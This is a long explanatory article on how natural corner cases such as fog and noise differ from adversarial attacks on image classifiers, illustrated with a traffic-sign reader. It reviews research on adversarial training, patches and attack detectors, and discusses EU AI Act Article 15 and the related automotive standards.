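Zhang and colleagues included a hybrid method, AT-PR, which runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other errors, because removing the largest region should reduce random errors most. On CIFAR-10, it kept clean accuracy at 86.35%, with a robust accuracy of 44.01% under AutoAttack and a probabilistic robustness of 95.46% under the strongest noise, but each pass took 160 seconds.

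PRBench's results conflict with the 2019 experiment mostly because the two studies tested different changes to the input. PRBench measured probabilistic robustness using only small random changes drawn from uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise (Laplace noise is like Gaussian noise, but large values are more frequent). Laugros and colleagues also found that adversarial training greatly improved robustness to Gaussian noise, but it reduced robustness to shifts and to changes in contrast and brightness, which PRBench's measure did not include. PRBench's results are therefore good evidence about how a model handles a noisy sensor, but almost no evidence about how it handles fog.

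### Fine detail and broad patterns

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the pattern by splitting images into spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, like the shading of a sky, and high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, like fine texture. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so Gaussian noise, which spreads evenly over all frequencies, mainly disturbs the fine detail. Blur removes that detail, while fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the broad patterns.

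Networks can use fine detail that people hardly see. Yin and colleagues removed most of the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, which left pictures that looked almost blank. A network trained and tested on these pictures classified more than 50% of them correctly. When they removed the high frequencies instead, leaving only blobs of colour, a network could still classify more than 30% correctly.

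Researchers tested which frequencies matter to a trained network by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always at the same overall strength, and counting the errors. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but more at the very lowest. Both kinds of training seem to make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, so it copes better when a disturbance damages fine detail but worse when it damages broad patterns.

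The same division appears in plain accuracy on simulated disturbances of CIFAR-10, averaged over five strengths:

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
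| Mean of all 15 disturbances | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Whether adversarial training helps on average depends here on how the average is calculated. It raised mean accuracy by almost four points. But Yin and colleagues also calculated a mean corruption error, which compares the errors under each disturbance with those of the ordinary network, set at 100. The adversarially trained network scored 108, which is worse. This is largely because the ordinary network makes few errors when brightness changes, so a rise from 5% to 13% counts as two and a half times as many errors.

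AutoAugment trains a model on a varied mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test also used them, and AutoAugment still improved accuracy under nearly every disturbance, including fog and low contrast. For a sign reader that must work in bad weather but faces no attacker, varied augmentation looks like a better choice than adversarial training.

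The frequency explanation works less well for broad patterns. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise" with the same strength at each frequency as simulated fog, but with random patterns. Training on it lowered accuracy in fog at every density, from 96% to 91% in the thinnest fog and from 74% to 46% in the thickest, although it should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that a network can ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because the broad patterns contain most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also treats robustness to fog, haze and low contrast as harder to achieve than robustness to noise.

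How much fine detail an attack contains depends on the network it targets. Against an ordinary network, PGD produced changes with more high-frequency content than natural images have, but against an adversarially trained network, the changes had a frequency profile much like that of natural images. Yin and colleagues therefore don't expect defences such as JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, to withstand an attacker who searches the remaining frequencies.

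### How strong the attacks in training should be

Most of the studies that found little benefit from adversarial training used networks trained to resist fairly strong attacks. Kireev and colleagues varied the attack strength used in training on CIFAR-10 and found that it made a large difference. Accuracy under simulated disturbances was about 74.5% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the usual limit of 8/255, and 82.7% with adversarial training at a limit of 1/255, which is a single brightness step.

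Training with stronger attacks lowers clean accuracy, and accuracy on disturbed images tends to fall with it. The limit on attack size that works best for disturbances is therefore much smaller than the limits commonly used to defend against attackers. Adversarial training can serve both purposes, but a developer who tunes it for one will probably get a network poorly suited to the other. The balance also varies between networks. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained network gained accuracy on disturbed images on average, even though its clean accuracy was only 87%.

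Kireev and colleagues compared several kinds of training, each with its best settings, on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They measured accuracy under simulated disturbances.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, limit on each pixel value | 82.7% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, limit on straight-line length | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5% | 46.7% |
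| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with attacks on internal layers | 89.6% | 61.1% |

On the larger ImageNet photographs, adversarial training alone gained less than one point, so the CIFAR-10 result may be weak evidence of how the method would perform with a real camera. Combining it with AugMix did improve on AugMix alone on both datasets. For that combination, Kireev and colleagues let the attack change the activations in several layers of the network as well as the pixels. Training with Gaussian noise had an advantage in this comparison because Gaussian noise was also one of the test disturbances.

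The two rows for Gaussian noise show how an average case differs from a worst case. Random noise of a given standard deviation nearly always has about the same total length. A network that receives it on every training image therefore learns to handle changes of that length, but its training doesn't control how it responds to smaller ones. When Kireev and colleagues trained a network with a standard deviation of 0.05, its loss was lowest at a noise level just below 0.05 and rose when the noise was weaker or stronger. Leaving half the training images clean largely fixed this. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because its search covers every change up to the size limit.

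Adversarial training with a limit on straight-line length improved average accuracy in all four groups of disturbances: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. But accuracy in fog and at low contrast still fell, as it did with noise training. Choosing a better limit reduces the overall loss of accuracy from adversarial training but does not remove the weakness that Yin and colleagues described.

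### Can augmentation help against attacks?

Some newer kinds of augmentation are thought to improve adversarial robustness. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbalzadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier studies disagreed. Three papers reported that Mixup improved resistance to attacks, while another, which combined Mixup with adversarial training, reported that resistance got worse. Nearly all of these papers also used classical augmentation such as flips and rotations, so it was unclear which part of the training made the difference.

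Eghbalzadeh and colleagues tested five newer augmentation methods on CIFAR images, both alone and combined with classical ones. The newer methods included Mixup, cutting pieces out of images and adding images from a generative model, and the tests used ten different shares of augmented images. The newer methods improved adversarial robustness only when combined with the classical ones, and could reduce it when used alone. The effect also depended on the share of augmented images. Augmentation can therefore somewhat raise or lower a network's resistance to attacks, so a developer can't assume that it will help.

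Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues report a more hopeful result for one disturbance in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (June 2026). Using small networks that classify pictures of clothing, they recorded how a disturbance or an attack changed the activations in one layer. They then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. Noise modelled on rotation, for example, raised accuracy on rotated pictures from 28% to 63%.

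They then tested how well this protection transferred. Noise modelled on one attack also helped against other attacks, and noise modelled on the effects of Gaussian noise protected against attacks about as well. Noise modelled on most other natural disturbances gave little or no protection against attacks, though noise modelled on snow or impulse noise helped somewhat. Protection transferred little between natural disturbances, except among types of noise and between snow and brightness. For example, noise modelled on motion blur did not help with rotated pictures.

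This fits the earlier finding that random noise has more in common with attacks than fog or rotation does. The protection against attacks seems to conflict with PRBench, where training with noise left a robust accuracy of zero under AutoAttack. But Preble and colleagues put the noise inside the network and shaped it to match the changes there, and unshaped noise protected far less. Gradient masking may also make the protection look stronger than it is. Adversarial training was still better against attacks, with an accuracy of 74% under a PGD attack, compared with 57% for the best comparable noise-based network.

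### Robust and non-robust features

Researchers often explain these results by the kinds of patterns, or *features*, that a network uses. A *robust feature*, such as the outline of a kidney in a scan, still indicates the correct label after a small adversarial change. A *non-robust feature* also helps predict the label in ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate a different label with a change too small to see.

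Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether such fragile features are useful in medical images. They adapted an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues from 2019:

1. Train a network on labelled images.
2. Alter each correctly classified training image slightly, so that the network outputs a randomly chosen wrong label.
3. Give the altered image that wrong label. To a doctor, it looks like an unchanged scan with a mistake in its label.
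4. Train a new network only on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In step 3, the labels no longer match the visible anatomy, so the new network can learn only from the tiny changes. It should do no better than guessing unless those changes contain patterns that also occur in real images. It did better than guessing on all five datasets. On tissue slides, it reached 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%.

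Mouton and colleagues then used adversarial training to make networks rely mainly on robust features. On tissue slides, this lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it on images with simulated disturbances from 24.9% to 45.8%. On retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.6% on ordinary images and rose from 27.7% to 60.9% on disturbed ones. Disturbed accuracy improved on four of the five datasets, the exception being chest X-rays for pneumonia. (These figures give each class equal weight.)

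Gains this large are hard to reconcile with the claim that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Yet Laugros and colleagues had used the same distinction between features to explain why adversarial training doesn't help with disturbances. The distinction alone can't show which view is right, because a "robust" feature here is only one that survives small adversarial changes. A difference in brightness between two broad areas could survive those changes and still disappear in fog. Whether adversarial training helps with a disturbance depends on which features the network switches to and whether the disturbance damages them.

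Mouton and colleagues averaged over several disturbances, including noise, blur and changes in contrast, so the average can improve even if results on some of them get worse. They used small images of 32 by 32 pixels and did not compare adversarial training with data augmentation, which they acknowledge might narrow the gap. A hospital that knows its scanner produces blurred or noisy images should therefore try training on such images before it accepts a loss of ten points or more on clear ones.

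## Where does the distinction break down?

Some situations don't fit neatly under corner cases or adversarial examples. An attacker can turn a road sign by a few degrees instead of computing a pattern of pixel changes, or put tape on the sign and rely on the weather to help cause the error. After a failure, investigators may not know whether there was an attacker.

### Attacks made from ordinary disturbances

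Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, built attacks from 24 changes that could happen to almost any photograph: geometric changes such as rotation, random noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. Each change has settings, such as the angle of a rotation, and the attacker looks for the worst setting within a limit:

*γ̂* = argmax over *γ* ≤ *γ*_max of *L*(*f*(*T*(*γ*, *x*)), *y*).

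Here *T*(*γ*, *x*) is the photograph *x* after a change with settings *γ*, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. Following the gradient worked badly because the loss rises and falls many times as the settings vary, so Sehwag and colleagues drew 50 random settings for each photograph and kept the most harmful one. An attacker who can see the network's confidence could do the same without knowing anything about its internals.

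A ResNet-50 classified 68.4% of unmodified ImageNet photographs correctly. Its robust accuracy averaged 21.4% over 24 attacks and fell to 0.1% under coarse noise, which alters blocks of pixels.

That last figure does not mean that coarse noise nearly always causes an error. If a share *p* of random changes to a photograph cause an error, the chance that at least one of *k* draws does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This grows quickly with *k*:

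| Share of random changes that cause an error | At least one error in 50 draws | At least one error in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 39% |

By this formula, an average failure rate of 13% under random coarse noise could be enough to reduce accuracy to 0.1% in a test with 50 draws. The true rate may be much higher, but we can't tell from the published figure. An engineer who wants to know how a noisy camera will affect the network needs the accuracy measured with a single draw.

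Sehwag and colleagues then trained a network with one randomly chosen transformation per image, which is plain data augmentation. Its average robust accuracy over the 24 attacks rose to 50.0%, and its clean accuracy rose to 71.8%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this method gave similar accuracy to training on the worst of ten random versions of each image, which took six times as much computation.

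Augmentation helps against some attacks as well as in corner cases. Training on random changes lowers *p*, the share of changes that are harmful, which also hurts an attacker who has only 50 tries. If training cuts *p* from 5% to 0.5%, this attacker's chance of success falls from 92% to 22%. Such training works best for changes with few settings, such as rotation. Fifty random angles cover a range of 30 degrees either way fairly thoroughly, and so do the random angles in training, so neither the attacker nor the training is likely to miss much. Coarse noise has far more possible patterns, and it remained one of the hardest attacks to resist after training.

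The protection is narrower than the 50.0% average suggests, because that figure is a mean over attackers who can each use only one kind of change. An attacker who can choose among all 24 can always pick the most effective, so accuracy against that attacker must be lower. On ImageNet, training on one kind of change raised robust accuracy under other changes in the same group by 6 to 20 points, but lowered it under changes from other groups by 0.25 points on average. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of augmentation, because the original network was trained without any, even the usual flips and crops.

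Augmentation with all 24 changes gave no protection against small pixel changes. On the ten-class subset, a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by 2/255. When Sehwag and colleagues added pixel attacks to the training, robust accuracy against them reached 64%, and robustness to the other changes fell by only 1 to 5 points. A network's robustness to a change seems to depend much more on whether it was trained on that change than on whether the change is classed as an attack.

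Some attackers don't need to alter anything. The sign reader in the earlier example misreads 1.43% of signs overall but 50% in night rain. Someone who wants it to fail can wait for a wet night, when an error on any one image is 35 times as likely as it is overall. The image is an ordinary photograph of an ordinary sign, but the overall error rate badly underestimates the danger because the attacker has chosen the conditions. The error rate for night rain is the right measure, and a good assessment of corner cases will already include it.

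So the two kinds of measurement aren't interchangeable, even for realistic attacks. Measuring the failure rate in each condition is enough if the attacker can only choose when to attack. If the attacker can try 50 versions, the test needs to try 50 too, and if the attacker can compute pixel changes, the test needs to search thoroughly for changes that cause failures.

### Patches seen through a noisy camera

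An *adversarial patch* is a printed picture, such as a sticker, that an attacker designs to make a network make mistakes when it appears in the scene. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with such patches added, both alone and combined with moderate camera noise. They used ten published patches that other researchers had designed against three older networks. The table gives accuracy for five of the classifiers.

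| Network | Clean | Patch | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 67.0% | 66.1% |

All ten networks did worse with a patch and noise than with a patch alone. The last two in the table were far more robust than the rest. They are *transformers*, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other.

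It is less clear whether noise makes the patches themselves more dangerous, because Kumar and Agarwal did not report accuracy under noise alone. For ResNet-50, the patch alone left about 74% of the original accuracy. If Gaussian noise alone reduced accuracy from 82.7% to about 27%, the two effects would produce the 19.7% in the table without interacting. That would be a large drop for moderate noise, but only a test of noise without patches can rule it out.

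Their figures for attack success are better evidence. These appear to count only images that received the label the patch was designed to produce, since they are far lower than the error rates. Noise alone should seldom produce that particular label, yet adding Gaussian noise raised the success rate for ResNet-50 from 7.0% with a patch alone to 27.7%. The rate rose for every network under every kind of noise. Noise probably weakens the evidence for the true object more than it weakens the patch's bold printed pattern.

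The results for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, are weaker evidence. Patches lowered the accuracy of five detectors by 3 to 5 points on the usual scale, and adding noise lowered it by another 13 to 18. The noise alone could have caused most of that second drop.

Combined failures look like trouble for separate assessment, because a failure with tape and fog belongs to neither test. But the two parts still have different origins. The attacker chooses the tape, and chance supplies the fog. A test can treat each part accordingly by taking the worst case over the first and the average over the second:

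max over *a* of P(*f*(*h*(*a*(*x*))) ≠ *y*), with *h* drawn from *ω*.

Here *a* is a permitted attack on the scene *x*, and *h* is a disturbance drawn from *ω*, the distribution of disturbances the system encounters in use. Attackers have accounted for random variation in this way for years. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the formula for the original 2017 patch attack, which searches for the patch that works best on average over many photographs, positions and transformations.

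How often a disturbance occurs can change which attack is most effective. Suppose one arrangement of tape makes the sign reader fail on 90% of clear images but only 10% of foggy ones, and another makes it fail on 60% of both. Where 2% of images are foggy, the first arrangement succeeds 88% of the time and is the more effective attack. In a valley where half the images are foggy, it succeeds only 50% of the time and is less effective than the second. Testers who look for attacks only on clear images would miss this, so they need the weather statistics from the corner-case assessment.

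Few people have run such tests. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes a similar gap in software for detecting AI-generated media. Online platforms process uploaded files, but most earlier attacks assumed that the detector would receive them unaltered. The paper's attack includes an approximation of this processing in its search from the start.

### Detectors that look for instability

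Testers know whether they made an adversarial example, but an investigator who has only a misread image from a car doesn't know whether it is adversarial or a corner case, and might hope to use software to find out.

Many detectors rely on the fact that attackers usually stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the altered image just across the decision boundary. A second small change can easily push it back. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, use this directly by attacking every incoming image and counting the steps until its label changes. If *α* is the number of steps, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary images, they calculate

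*z* = (*α* − *μ*)/*σ*

and flag the image if *z* is below a threshold. A threshold of −1.28 flags about 10% of ordinary images by mistake. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average of 14 queries to the network for an adversarial example and 65 for an ordinary image. The detector caught 93.0% of the adversarial examples, at a setting that could wrongly flag up to 26% of the ordinary images.

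A corner case can be unstable too. A foggy sign that the network barely recognises also lies near the decision boundary, and one that it misreads may as well. Zhao and colleagues count an image as ordinary only if the network classifies it correctly, so their tests leave out misread corner cases, which an investigator needs to tell apart from attacks. One of their results suggests that this omission matters. On a weaker CIFAR-10 network with only 80.3% test accuracy, the best version of their method reached an AUC of 0.71 against one-step attacks. They explain that most ordinary images were also easy to attack on that network.

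An attacker who knows about the detector can push the image further past the boundary, where it is more stable. This takes a larger change, so Zhao and colleagues added adversarial training and a second detector for large changes. They report that the combination reduced the success rate of such attacks on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 0%.

### What the 96.43% measures

Kaul and colleagues compare two descriptions of each image. The first is the network's internal activity, in which an attacked image moves towards examples of the wrong class. The second is the image with every pixel value rounded to an adjacent prime number. For example, 0.38 is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit determines whether it becomes 0.37 or 0.41. Here, an attacked image tends to keep much the same neighbours as the original. They then use a small classifier to look for mismatches between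 the two sets of neighbours.

The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise from a standard corruption benchmark, to show that it doesn't simply react to any noise. The reported detection accuracy is 96.43%, which is the share of images that the detector sorted correctly into "clean" and "adversarial". This figure doesn't measure whether the classifier labelled the images correctly.

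Kaul and colleagues don't state how strong the noise was or which images made up the two classes, and the second omission is serious. If the detector had to separate attacked images from noisy but unattacked ones, 96.43% is a good result. If the noisy images counted as adversarial, it would mean the detector classifies noise as an attack. They conclude that the detector does not classify natural corruptions as attacks, which fits only the first reading. The false alarm rate on noisy images would have shown which reading is correct.

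Unlike the noise test, a separate test included an attacker who adapted to the detector. This attacker knew everything except the secret bits, and the detection rate was still 84% to 90%.

They also do not report results for the benchmark's other 14 corruptions, such as fog, snow and JPEG compression. Noise is a poor substitute for them. *TASTE* (2026), which tests detectors of unusual inputs on both corruptions and attacks, reports large differences between types of corruption.

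The main experiments by Kaul and colleagues suggest what might happen, because three of their "attacks" are ordinary disturbances with fixed or random settings: a Gaussian blur, a rotation by 8 degrees and a change to five random pixels. The detector flagged 73% of the blurred images as adversarial, 95% of the rotated ones and 96% of those with altered pixels. Kaul and colleagues count these as successes. But a sign on a leaning post could easily be 8 degrees off vertical, and flagging it as adversarial would be a false alarm. Even if they kept only rotated images that the network misread, those would be corner cases, since nobody chose the angle to deceive that network.

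*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a fuller test of a related kind of detector, which checks whether a prediction survives small changes to the image. The test covers 19 corruptions at five strengths on 14 networks. On four of the networks, it adds an attacker who looks for a wrong label that survives the detector's changes with similar confidence.

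Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The noise test's other figures are consistent with a detector that catches 96% of attacks and wrongly flags about 3% of other images. If a fleet of cars processes a million images a day and 100 of them are attacks, this detector would catch 96 attacks and raise about 30,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 300 would be real.

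### Why one image cannot prove intent

Even a better detector could not always distinguish adversarial examples from corner cases, because an attacker and an accident can produce the same image. How much a single image can show about its origin depends on how the attacker made it.

Suppose an attacker draws 50 rotated versions of a sign at random, from the angles that occur on real roads, and submits the most harmful one. Each draw has only the ordinary chance of producing a given image, so that image is at most 50 times as likely to come from this attacker as from an accident. If there is one such attack for every 10,000 accidents, the odds that an image came from an attack are at most 1 to 200, however suspicious it looks. A finely computed pixel pattern, by contrast, can be strong evidence that somebody ran a search, since random noise would practically never produce it, but that person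 may have been a developer testing the system.

Repeated failures can be much stronger evidence of an attack than a single one. Three suspicious images from unconnected occasions could each multiply the odds by up to 50, or 125,000 times in all, which would turn odds of 1 to 10,000 into about 12 to 1 in favour of an attack. The odds can't be multiplied this way if the failures share a cause. If a lorry has bent a signpost, for example, every passing car will photograph the same crooked sign, so a thousand failures are no stronger evidence of an attack than one.

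*USAD* (2026) shows that examining images in groups can help a detector. It compares batches of 50 with a reference set. Its two measures detected 99.57% and 99.93% of attacked batches at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of batches from a new collection of ordinary photographs. The new photographs differed only slightly from the old ones, so this result doesn't show how the method would react to a larger change, such as a week of fog. A batch test may also miss an attacker who alters one image in a thousand.

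Logs can help distinguish causes that look alike in a single image. For the sign reader, they should record the place, time and weather, which car took the image, and the frames before and after it.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many cars misread one sign in all weathers | Something on or near that sign | Whether tape, graffiti or bird droppings, and why they are there |
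| One car misreads many signs | Its camera or software | Whether the part is faulty or somebody interfered with it |
| Many cars misread many signs, but only in fog | The fog | Whether anyone took advantage of it |
| Someone submits hundreds of similar images before a failure | A search for errors | Whether it was an attack or a test |

The last pattern is useful because attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, as Evtimov and colleagues found in deployed systems. But it appears only if the attacker works out the attack on the system itself rather than on a copy of the network. To establish intent, investigators usually need evidence from outside the system, such as a witness or the roll of tape.

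When the cause of some errors is unknown, an assessor can still give a range for the accidental failure rate. If a fleet misreads 30 of ten million images and 10 of those errors might be attacks, the rate is between two and three per million. Developers can usually start on a repair before the cause is known, because a system that misreads crooked signs needs more training on them whether the signs were bent by accident or deliberately.

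### How the input was selected

How an input was selected is a sound basis for distinguishing corner cases from adversarial examples, but its appearance is a poor one. Selection matters because a failure rate predicts future failures only if nobody picked the inputs to make the model fail.

The usual definition of a nominal input, that nobody has tampered with the image, therefore needs a small addition. It should also require that nobody picked the occasion to make the model fail, since an attacker who waits for night rain doesn't tamper with anything.

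Testers can select inputs to different degrees, from taking a single random draw, to keeping the worst of 50 draws, to running a full search with the gradient. They nearly always know which method they used, and they should report it with the result, including the number of draws.

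## What do standards and laws require, and what does a separate assessment look like?

The EU's AI Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next, and the car industry has one standard for hazards that arise without a fault and another for cybersecurity. The rules therefore favour assessing attacks separately, but they leave most decisions to developers. The Act doesn't specify a maximum failure rate or how strong an attack a system must withstand, and most of the European standards that should supply the details are unfinished.

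### Article 15, paragraphs 4 and 5

Article 15 of the Act covers *high-risk* AI systems, which include some used in employment or law enforcement and some that serve as safety components of products. It requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, for example through a backup. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised people to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It names adversarial examples and *poisoning*, which means tampering with the training data or with ready-made components of a model.

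The cause of the error determines which paragraph applies. If the wind blows a strip of tape onto a 30 sign and the sign reader outputs 80, paragraph 4 applies. If someone sticks the same strip there to make cars speed up, paragraph 5 applies. An investigator may not be able to tell which happened, but the provider has to meet both requirements.

Corner cases fit paragraph 4 a little awkwardly. Fog is neither an error nor a fault, and a sign reader that misreads a snow-covered sign may be working as designed. One could stretch "inconsistencies" in the environment to include fog, or rely on paragraph 1, which requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. Either reading gives a provider reason to test in fog. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, lists reports of robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions" separately from cybersecurity tests.

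The two subjects also differ in how much measurement the Article calls for. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. A buyer might therefore learn how often a system is right on ordinary inputs and nothing about how it performed against an attacker.

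### Later dates and missing standards

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by then generally needs to comply only if its design changes significantly. Developers who retrain a network to cope with fog would have to work out whether that counts as a significant change.

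The standards give providers a practical way to show compliance. If a system conforms to a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have so far published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

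A separate draft standard, prEN 18282, covers attacks. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026. It covers adversarial examples and poisoning in nearly the same words as Article 15(5). According to the summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. Such criteria could be useful because Article 15 only requires solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

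It is less clear where the robustness requirements will appear. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a draft on which Serbia's standards institute took comments until January 2026, covered accuracy and robustness. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's official quality portal, gives the same number to a draft on transparency. None of the European drafts listed there has "robustness" in its title, but the list includes only major standards, so the requirements may have moved to a part that it leaves out.

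CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that an AI standard can skip the final formal vote if the first round of voting and comments is positive. The committee will then deal with the comments in the next version, so a national body that thinks the attack tests in a draft are too weak may have to wait until then for its objection to be addressed.

Developers can already use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Using it does not give them the legal presumption of conformity, which comes only with harmonised standards.

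### Cars, aircraft and machines

Article 15 will not apply directly to a sign reader built into a car. The Act divides the products in Annex I into two sections, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail systems as examples from Section B. For Section B products, the Act relies on each industry's own legislation to adopt the requirements. A sign reader that only reminds the driver of the limit may not count as a safety component, since the amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance. One that sets the car's speed probably would, because its failure could endanger people.

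Car makers divide the work among three standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system reaches its limits, such as a sign reader that misreads a 30 sign against a low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. The car industry's standards therefore address corner cases more clearly than Article 15 does. Tape on a sign is harder to assign to one standard, because the attacker exploits the car's software without touching its electronics. The manufacturer should decide which team will test for it before either starts work.

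Aviation is moving towards the same requirements through its own guidance and rules. EASA's guidance already covers both corner cases and evasion attacks. Under the European Union's amended rules, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. Engineers preparing for certification have sometimes left attacks for others to address. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for a group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, sets out the main obstacles to certifying systems that use machine learning. It treats probabilistic assessment and robustness as two separate challenges, and excludes cybersecurity from its scope.

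Machine builders now have less room to do that. The Omnibus moves machinery to Section B, but it requires the Commission to write the relevant high-risk requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Those requirements include Article 15, so machine builders can expect to have to address attacks as well as dust and vibration.

### One list for fog and attackers

The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue uses a different design. Poretschkin and colleagues put adversarial examples on the same list as sensor noise and bad weather, and ask developers to treat every item on the list in the same way:

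1. List the disturbances to expect in the operating domain.
2. Estimate how often each one will occur and how strong it will be.
3. Estimate how likely it is to cause an error at each strength, and how much damage the error could do.
4. Set the *application boundary*, the strength up to which the system should still work. For a pedestrian detector, this could be the share of a person that may be hidden.
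5. Choose a measure of robustness, set a target interval for each type of disturbance, and test whether the system meets it. The targets can vary with the strength of the disturbance.

Beyond the boundary, the system should detect that it can't handle the situation and do something safe, such as handing control to the user. The catalogue also calls for evidence that developers have searched for corner cases, and for checks on the system's outputs. For example, if a detector estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 km/h, a second unit should check the result.

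Listing corner cases and adversarial examples together makes it less likely that a safety team and a security team will both overlook attacks. It also makes developers estimate the damage from the two in the same terms, and it can include failures of unknown origin, such as misread crooked signs. Because the catalogue sets targets by type, good results in fog can't make up for poor results under attack.

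The design has a problem at the second step. Weather records can show how often fog occurs, but attacks become more common once people learn that a system is easy to fool. Suppose that a fleet's logs show no taped signs in three years. An assessor might put the frequency close to zero and conclude that the risk is negligible. Then someone posts a video of an arrangement of tape that works, and the same arrangement on one busy road affects 10,000 cars a day. The assessor's estimate was accurate at the time, but it didn't predict how common attacks would become.

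The third step has a similar problem, since an average error rate can't predict the success of an attacker who reuses one change that works.

Poretschkin and colleagues may have been thinking of more than attacks, since they describe adversarial examples as generally a sign of weaknesses in the model, which matter even without an attacker. A frequency makes sense for measuring how often a small accidental change will trigger such a weakness. For deliberate attacks, developers would do better to record *exposure*: who can reach the system's inputs, what an attack would require and what the attacker would gain. Poretschkin and colleagues partly address this in their catalogue, where they note that adversarial examples are especially relevant to systems with a publicly accessible interface, such as a free online service or a surveillance camera in a public place.

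### The sign reader in ordinary use

A complete assessment of the sign reader could combine the catalogue's targets for each type with separate tests for accidents and attacks. The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative.

After the network misread 1.43% of images, the developers retrained it. They now want to know how well it will work on the road. They first define its operating domain as speed limit signs on public roads in Germany and Sweden, by day and night, at distances of 10 to 60 metres. The sign may lean by up to 15 degrees, and snow or leaves may cover up to a third of it. The domain includes fog if a driver could still read the sign from 50 metres. In worse conditions, the sign reader should report that it has no reading.

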